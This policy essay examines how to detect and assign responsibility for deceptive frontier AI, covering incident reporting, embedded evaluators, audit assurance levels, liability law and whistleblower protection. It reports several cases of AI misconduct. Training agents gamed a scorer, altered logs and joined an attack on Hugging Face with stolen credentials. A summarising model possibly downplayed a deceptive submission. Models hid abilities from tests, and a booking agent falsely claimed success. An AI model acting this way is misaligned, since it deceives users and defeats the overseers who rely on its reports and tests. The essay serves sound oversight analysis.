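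The penalty does little to offset the incentive to stay silent. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in delays and lost business, and a concealed incident has a one-in-ten chance of coming to light. With a maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine for silence is at most $100,000. A company may still have good reasons to report, because confidentiality lowers the cost of reporting and the reputational damage from exposure may be much greater than the fine, but a law shouldn't rely on those reasons.

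One remedy is to require companies to look for deception. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but not a model that deceives only its own developer. Legislators could extend the monitoring duty to attempts to disable or mislead oversight, and start the reporting period when a reasonably careful developer would have discovered the incident.

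Another option is to reduce penalties for developers that report deception. In 2025, a California working group recommended that AI incident reporting resemble the systems in aviation and health care, according to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*. In American aviation, a pilot who makes an unintentional mistake and reports it to a confidential programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The programme doesn't protect people who commit crimes or cause accidents. An AI version could waive fines for late discovery if the company reported promptly once it knew, kept its logs and had been running the required monitors. It could also raise the fine for deliberate concealment well above $1 million.

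Even with both remedies, a low number of reports would be hard to interpret. A company that files two a year may have well-behaved models, weak monitors or a narrow definition of what it must report. Publishing the number of agent runs each company monitored, and the share of planted test incidents its monitors caught, would help distinguish these explanations. If a company monitored a million runs, caught 90% of the planted incidents and reported two real ones, the low count would be fairly reassuring. If it monitored a thousand runs and caught 20%, the same two reports would be a reason to investigate.

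## Who should check what developers say?

A developer that monitors its models poorly or plays down incidents can file reports that look reassuring. People outside the company could check those reports, but deception makes this harder than an ordinary audit. An auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can ask its bank. There is no similar record of what a model would do in a new situation, so an evaluator has to infer it from tests and past behaviour. The company wants those tests to go well, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

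Suppose a company runs ten tests for sandbagging and publishes only the seven that found none. An evaluator with access to the company's records could discover the other three. But if the model hid its ability in all ten tests without being detected, the records would support a false conclusion even if the company published every result. Only new tests of the model could expose the error.

### What developers publish about themselves

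A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The developer pays for the tests, chooses them and decides what to publish. Some developers are still candid, as OpenAI was about the difficulty of monitoring GPT-6 Astra. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a similar report with each new frontier model. The report must state how far third-party evaluators took part, but the law doesn't require developers to involve any. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

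Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld a bad result. Better reporting would help with the first problem. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what an outside evaluation should disclose, including the version of the system tested, the tools it could use and the methods used to draw out its abilities. These details would let readers judge published tests but wouldn't reveal unpublished ones.

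### Evaluators invited by developers

Developers have long invited outsiders to test models, but in the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic reported some sycophancy in every model it studied from either company except OpenAI's o3. A competitor has the staff and computing power to test a model well, and little reason to exaggerate its safety. But each company needed the other's permission, and either might soften its findings if it expected to be tested next. The models were also already available to customers when they were tested.

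Before 2026, evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Testing a finished model also cannot show whether the company's monitors cover all its agents, or how staff respond to an alarm.

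An evaluator can also ask for internal records. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it saw an unredacted draft critique by Anthropic's own staff and sample data from earlier tests. It also had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions that METR's review relied on most. This works well with an honest company that might have reasoned badly, but it offers little protection against one that would lie on the checklist. METR also couldn't publish the answers for others to challenge.

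### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would embed independent evaluators, and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On 29 September, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and CNBC reported that it was still unclear who would pay the evaluators, what they would see and who they would report to.

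Anthropic moved first, in October, when it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without the architecture, METR would find it hard to verify the kind of report on opaque reasoning that Redwood Research has proposed.

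Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a company can redact. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence might help other developers move faster. METR published a table of which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, though they have to trust METR's reading of it. The assessment was about how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but an evaluator studying deception would often need similarly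 sensitive evidence about training.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will examine whether models try to subvert oversight, whether training encourages this, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.
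- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) and plans a separate assessment of its monitors.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

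These are useful subjects, but the access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see a handful of models, with their raw chains of thought, and selected tests and transcripts. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and any requests for more access. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

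Transluce's terms bar it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a particular problem for detecting deception. An internal model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. If Transluce found a similar model deceiving its overseers, the board's committee would receive the full findings but the public would not.

Evaluators also need to hear from employees, who may know things that aren't in the records. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must involve OpenAI before speaking substantively with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies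 that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

Apollo can't publish something it learns only from an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of this rule and concludes that the programme is welcome but falls short of Altman's pledge. A formal confirmation at least gives outsiders something to check. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal but not the underlying fact.

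Employees may also be afraid to talk. CNBC reports that by October OpenAI had dismissed three people for "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who led the 2025 paper on chain-of-thought monitorability, believe OpenAI fired them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Whoever is right, employees who have followed the dispute may hesitate to volunteer concerns to evaluators.

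### What METR could check after the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the July attack is the best public example of what evaluators can learn by working inside a developer. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They agreed on seven questions with OpenAI, which set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, according to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

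At first OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 from a broader search for agents that had used a shared message board. Allowing for overlap, METR had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. It also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

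METR checked whether the transcripts were complete by choosing 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This method makes it harder for a company to hide transcripts selectively, but it doesn't detect anything missing from the board's records, which also came from OpenAI.

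The agents had to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that would prove they had succeeded. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks.

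They didn't simply submit those flags, because they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to replace the target software, alter their logs or tamper with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined, grew out of this work. METR concluded from the agents' reasoning that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal the answers, and that they recognised the attack was outside their task. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't checking transcripts, so the flags the agents already had would have earned full marks.

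This account depended on the chains of thought. Someone who saw only the break-in might reasonably have concluded that the agents' goal was to get the answer key. But METR couldn't query the internal model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR could read what the model had written in July but couldn't change the circumstances to see whether the model would act differently.

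The agreed scope excluded other important questions. METR didn't investigate the unauthorised message boards that agents had used in training since May, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents had used the board to attack other targets. It also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR thinks a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and judge whether the planned fixes would work, and that this could take weeks or months.

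Even the records METR had were too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were two million, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours per transcript and more than 70 years of full-time work for all 1,300. METR therefore had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although about 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model.

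This created a new opportunity for deception. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The copy of Sol that summarised the episode didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first copy might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the submission. METR found no clear lie in Sol's work but couldn't rule one out.

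Future investigators could have models from different developers read the same transcripts, then compare the models' accounts. Developers would probably refuse to send transcripts to a competitor, but an evaluator could run an open-weight model on the developer's premises. Its account would be somewhat less accurate if the open-weight model were less capable than the competitor's.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR's private version contained more than 100 extracts from raw chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes it. More seriously, METR acknowledges that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected its decisions during drafting and redaction. METR stands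 by its conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to enter would have had less need to consider how the next company would react.

### How much assurance can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper by Brundage and colleagues, comes from AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit.

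| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
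| AAL-3 | A fuller picture of systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | All this, and that the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

Only AAL-4 guards fully against a deceptive developer, and nobody can yet carry out an audit at that level. The lower levels can still catch careless lies, since a false statement may conflict with a log or an employee's account. METR's investigation seems closer to the lower levels, because OpenAI set the dates and supplied all the records.

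AAL-4 would not establish whether the model was deceptive. An auditor might confirm that a company had handed over every record, but the model could still have altered some of those records or hidden an ability during every test. Ruling this out would require an honest company, reliable deception detectors, and tests that the model can't recognise as tests.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit can go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would combine occasional deep reviews with automatic monitoring, and would reassess after a major release or serious incident. They would also choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's.

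The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and these organizations would probably get more work if governments adopted its advice. But the paper doesn't overstate the evidence for today's audits, which makes its proposal easier to trust.

### Audits required by law

From 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. Before the governor signed the bill, the trade publication CIO Dive described the requirement as third-party audits on model safety issues. The legal duty matters because a company can't cancel the audit after a bad year. However, a yearly audit may cover a model the company has already replaced. The state could also require a shorter review after each major release or serious incident.

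Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed ways to organise AI auditing. SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with a state agency and given people a way to report an auditor's misconduct.

The certificate in SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to seek an audit, but also a reason to seek the most lenient auditor. If a deceptive model passed, the people it harmed might find it harder to win compensation. Registration would have made a bad auditor easier to identify, but it wouldn't have shown that an auditor could recognise sandbagging.

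The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for serious risks. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could be important as long as evaluators are scarce. The code also requires only "appropriate" access for evaluators, which one company might interpret as permission to question the model and another as access to its activations.

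The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office stronger powers than any invited evaluator has. The office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the company risks a fine if it refuses. The office would still need enough evidence to justify such a step, and testing a deceptive model might not produce it.

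### Government testers

Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, so neither has to please a client. OpenAI says their work has led to concrete improvements in its systems. But both rely on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and neither has a general legal power to block a release.

In the United States, political control has been a larger problem. *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay by a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, argues that a supposedly voluntary testing programme created by executive order became a licensing system in practice. The administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model at the time, and had OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval.

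CAISI couldn't supply the missing standard. Senior officials had fired its new director within days of hiring him, although he had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Its remaining staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period and couldn't communicate with other agencies. The essay's author works for a company with an interest in fewer restrictions, but the episode shows that a government can hold back a model without a good test for it, and can prevent its own capable testers from working.

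A legislature could reduce this risk by giving the institute's director a fixed term, publishing the criteria for each decision and requiring the institute to report its findings on a set schedule. A government could still cut the institute's budget, so it would be unwise to have only one public tester or to make a private evaluator's access depend on the same officials.

The table compares the main current arrangements.

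| Arrangement | Who pays | What the checker may see | Who controls publication | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Whatever the developer examines | The developer | The developer decides |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see, but not customer data, privileged information or architecture | METR, after redactions | None announced |
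| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests and transcripts | Transluce, after redactions and with nothing on internal-only models | None announced |
| External evaluation under the EU code | The code leaves this open | "Appropriate" access | Mainly the developer, which reports to the AI Office | None, but the AI Office can seek a recall |
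| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | What developers agree to share | The institutes, within their agreements | No general legal power, though the White House restricted two models in 2026 |

### Private or public auditors?

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, including nonprofits, because governments may lack the expertise, capacity and speed to do all the auditing. Private auditors can pay more than a government agency, and if there are several, one can challenge another's findings. They are also less affected by a change of president.

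The main difficulty is that evaluators depend on their clients. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for an embedded evaluation, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The arrangement is also in tension with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which lists independence, including financial independence, among the requirements for an evaluator.

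Accounting has had the same problem. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron than from auditing its accounts, which turned out to be fraudulent. In response, Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also recommend waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and rules to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor.

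Refusing payment removes only part of the dependence. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it can afford to turn down fees, but it still needs developers to give it access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered several developers, and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. A customer choosing between two models, or a regulator deciding which company to inspect first, would want those comparisons. A reader commented that the companies could silently leave the process at any time.

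Hatheway proposes a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing power and stable funding from governments and philanthropists. The institutes would study privacy and the reliability of information as well as national security. She compares this with medicine, where companies run clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. A public body can also have legal power to demand records, and it can handle classified information about weapons more easily than a private firm.

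Both kinds of auditor would compete for the same few specialists. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, doubts that METR's six people can audit a company as large as Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he notes that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents.

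Trade secrets will cause disputes whoever does the checking. Auditors also become targets for thieves. METR, for example, reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers can reasonably insist on strong security, but letting the audited company make the final decision on redactions is harder to justify. A regulator or court could settle disputes after seeing the full report, as European authorities do when a company claims that its credit-scoring method is secret.

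The best arrangement is probably for private audit firms to do most of the work and a public body to choose and pay them. The state would charge developers a levy, assign an accredited firm to each one and change the firm every few years. A developer would then have much less influence over its auditor's next contract. A team of thirty auditors for one developer, at $500,000 each, would cost $15 million a year. That would be 3% of revenue for a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million but only 0.03% for one with revenue of $50 billion, so smaller developers might need a lighter audit.

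This would fit the reasoning behind California's approach, known as "trust but verify". Singer and colleagues explain that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, policymakers therefore trust companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules.

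The argument for trusting companies to design their own precautions is fairly strong, because a detailed rule written in 2025 could already be obsolete. SB 53 is weaker on verification. The attorney general can sue over false statements, but the law doesn't provide for inspectors to go into a company and check whether its statements are true. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system.

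## How should responsibility be divided among developers, governments and researchers?

After an inspector establishes what went wrong, someone must still be held responsible, and several parties usually contribute when an AI system deceives someone. Suppose Daniel asks a travel agency's AI agent to cancel a €900 hotel booking before the free-cancellation deadline. The agent's connection to the hotel fails. Training has rewarded the underlying model for reporting success, so the agent tells Daniel that it has cancelled the booking, and the hotel charges him the full amount.

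The agency built its agent on a frontier developer's model. A university group had tested the model on 200 cancellations and published results showing no problems. An engineer at the developer had noticed false confirmations in the company's logs and told her manager, who did nothing. The agent misleads one customer in 200 this way. If it handles 100,000 cancellations a year, 500 people lose €900 each, or €450,000 in total.

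### The problem of many hands

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) applies to machine learning an argument that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum made in 1996. She described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. One is the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to say who is responsible, and each can blame another. The other three are that developers can excuse errors as unavoidable bugs, people can blame the computer, and companies can own software without accepting liability for it.

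The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, is a standard example. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. A programmer had made errors in the software, the manufacturer had left out hardware that prevented overdoses on earlier models, and operators were used to dismissing unexplained error messages. When hospitals reported the first injuries, the manufacturer replied that an overdose was impossible. No single mistake explains the deaths, but people may still have been at fault.

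The parties in Daniel's case have similar excuses. The travel agency relied on the developer and on a published test. The developer can say that the agency connected the model to an unreliable booking system without checking the result. The researchers reported what they found, and no regulator had received a complaint. All of them could add that the agent acted on its own.

### Negligence and strict liability

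Under the law of negligence, someone who carelessly harms another person has to compensate them. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a program costing €50,000 a year could check with the hotel before the agent confirms a cancellation, and that this would prevent €450,000 in losses. Leaving it out looks careless once a company knows about the problem, and the engineer's report shows that the developer knew.

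Daniel has a fairly good claim against the travel agency. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia decided a similar case, in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

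The developer is harder to hold liable. Daniel had no dealings with it, and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages when one stranger carelessly causes another a purely financial loss.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. A developer would pay even for lies that no reasonable precaution could have stopped, so it would have a reason to invent better detectors than courts would currently require. But careful companies also pay, and may raise prices or withdraw useful services. Product liability is usually a form of strict liability that applies only to defective products. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but need not prove that anyone was careless.

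Either rule deters companies only if people sue. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* notes that the threat of liability encourages precautions, but that relying heavily on lawsuits may undercompensate people whose losses are too small to justify suing. If one in ten of the 500 customers sued and won, the damages would total €45,000 a year, less than the check costs.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

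The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. Its preamble, which appears in the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), says that AI providers should count as manufacturers. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

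Both the travel agency and the developer could therefore be liable, the developer as the maker of a defective component. Neither could use its terms of service to avoid liability. A victim could demand the full amount from either, and the one that paid could try to recover a share from the other. Shared liability of this kind is a good answer to the problem of many hands, because the victim doesn't have to work out who contributed what.

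However, the directive doesn't cover Daniel's loss. It compensates people for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, for damage to property not used exclusively for work, and for the loss of data not used for work. The preamble excludes purely financial loss, privacy violations and discrimination. Banks may not cover such losses either. ActuIA reports that on 13 October JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear any losses.

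Suppose instead that the agent had falsely told Daniel that it had warned the hotel about his nut allergy, and he ended up in hospital. He could claim for his injury, but the companies might argue that a false sentence isn't a defective product, since the preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021, the Court of Justice held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Daniel could reply that the agent is software that failed to carry out a task. It is uncertain how courts will treat that reply under the new directive.

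The rules on evidence would help Daniel. Once he had shown that his claim was plausible, a court could order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs and the engineer's report. If they failed to do so, the court would presume that the agent was defective. The court would also have to presume a defect if Daniel showed that one was likely but technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove. The companies could try to rebut either presumption.

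They would also have a defence that matters particularly for deception. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The engineer's discovery would defeat this defence, even though the clean university test would support it. But if a model had hidden its behaviour from every available detector, the defence might well succeed. Member states may exclude the defence for specific categories of product when this serves the public interest.

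The directive also lets only individuals claim compensation, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. National governments still have to write the directive into their own law, and Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reports that only Hungary had done so by June 2026. In Britain, the Law Commission proposed similar treatment of software in October, but its final report isn't due until late 2027.

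### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law to help people bring claims based on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the law would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts would also have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm unless the company rebutted that presumption.

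The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal withdrawal followed that October, so claims based on fault still depend on national law. The disclosure power would probably not have helped Daniel anyway, since an agent that cancels hotel bookings is unlikely to count as high-risk.

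The incidents of 2026 revived the idea of an AI liability law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new one. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, replied that the EU already had a full rulebook in the AI Act. But that Act relies mainly on fines and corrective orders, which would not return Daniel's €900. Van Sparrentak's proposal would also fill a gap in the new directive, which lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service.

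### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame someone else (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

AB 316 therefore bars the companies from blaming the AI, but each can still blame the other. It also gives Daniel no new right to compensation, so he would need a claim under another rule. The developer could cite the clean test as evidence that it couldn't have foreseen the false confirmations, unless the engineer's report became known.

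### Misleading safety claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading safety claims whether or not a particular customer can prove a loss, but the misleading statement or omission has to matter to a reasonable customer's decision. If the developer advertised the university's result while withholding its own engineer's report, the FTC would probably have grounds to act.

Workado sold a tool that it said could identify AI-generated text with 98% accuracy. In 2025, the FTC said that the tool was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and ordered the company to stop making claims it couldn't support. A developer that exaggerated the performance of a deception detector could face a similar order.

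In October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also sought marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. The FTC had confirmed its investigation two weeks earlier but did not say whether it had found a violation.

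General consumer protection laws may last longer than rules written for AI. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a draft bill in Congress would override state laws on how companies build models, for three years, but keep general consumer protection laws. But these laws are a poor way to compensate customers. A first case often ends in an order to stop, and the FTC has found it harder to recover customers' money since the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* in 2021.

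### The "negligent falsehood" standard

Existing rules hold companies responsible for carelessness, defective products and misleading customers. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging what the AI system said. It defines a negligent falsehood as a statement that is unacceptably likely to be false, when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The judgment depends on the information the system had, what contemporary AI can understand, and how much certainty the subject requires. The system's reasons for making the statement are irrelevant.

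This avoids having to prove what a model believes. Evans and colleagues also worry that a rule requiring only honesty would reward "strategic delusion", in which a system comes to believe whatever is useful for it to say. Even without delusion, a company's spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know is false, and a network of AI systems could do the same. Evans and colleagues also reject a rule that depends on proven damage, because tracing the effects of a statement is expensive and some victims never learn they were deceived.

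In Daniel's case, the agent had received an error message from the booking system, and any modern model can read one. Its confirmation was therefore a negligent falsehood, and the transcript and the log would prove it. Responsibility would depend on the cause. The developer would be responsible if it had built a model that wasn't reliably truthful, and the travel agency would be responsible if it had told the agent to reassure customers whatever happened. If the hotel's system had wrongly reported a successful cancellation, the falsehood would probably not be negligent, and there would be no penalty.

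A standard against negligent false statements becomes stricter as AI improves, without new legislation. A mistake that was excusable for GPT-3 in 2021 may be negligent for a model in 2026. Unlike a ban on deception, the standard covers careless errors, but it doesn't cover misleading people with true statements or by saying nothing.

However, someone has to decide what is true. Evans and colleagues suggest certification bodies to assess systems and adjudicators to judge disputed statements, but warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship. In the United States, a general rule against AI falsehoods would also face a First Amendment challenge. It would be safer to start with an agent's statements about its own actions, such as "I have cancelled your booking" or "I ran the tests". Most of these can be checked against a log without an official view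 on politics or history.

### What Daniel would have to prove

| Rule | Who would answer for the €900 | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent misrepresentation | The travel agency | A screenshot, the hotel's charge, and proof that Daniel relied on the confirmation |
| Negligence by the developer | The developer, if the court accepts that it owed Daniel a duty | The engineer's report, and evidence that a check would have prevented the loss |
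| EU Product Liability Directive | Nobody, though both companies could answer for an injury | For an injury, medical records and enough facts to make the claim plausible |
| Withdrawn AI Liability Directive | Whoever was at fault under national law | Mostly the same as for negligence |
| AB 316 | Whoever is liable under another rule | None, because it only removes a defence |
| FTC action | A company that made misleading claims, though Daniel might receive nothing | The advertisement, and proof that it was misleading |
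| Negligent falsehood (proposed) | The developer or the travel agency, depending on the cause | The transcript and the log of the failed connection |

Daniel can win against the travel agency with a screenshot, but he probably needs the engineer's report to win against the developer, and he doesn't know the report exists.

### Employees who notice

An engineer who reports her company to a regulator might lose her job. A bill before Congress would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies from retaliation, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They would have to reasonably believe they were reporting a security vulnerability, a breach of federal AI law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried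 to speed it through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

California's SB 53 protects employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. SB 53 may not protect the engineer, because she may not hold such a job and false hotel cancellations are not a catastrophic danger. California's general whistleblower law might protect her better, since it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of any law.

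The European Union's whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of EU consumer protection law, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of its own rules. American legislators could offer similarly broad protection by covering anyone who reports a reasonable belief that a company's public claims about its AI are false. They could also protect disclosures to accredited evaluators. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni and Korbak has made this protection more urgent.

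Companies can fairly object that an employee may be mistaken or reveal trade secrets. A confidential channel to a regulator largely addresses this objection because the regulator can check the report before anyone publishes it.

### Researchers

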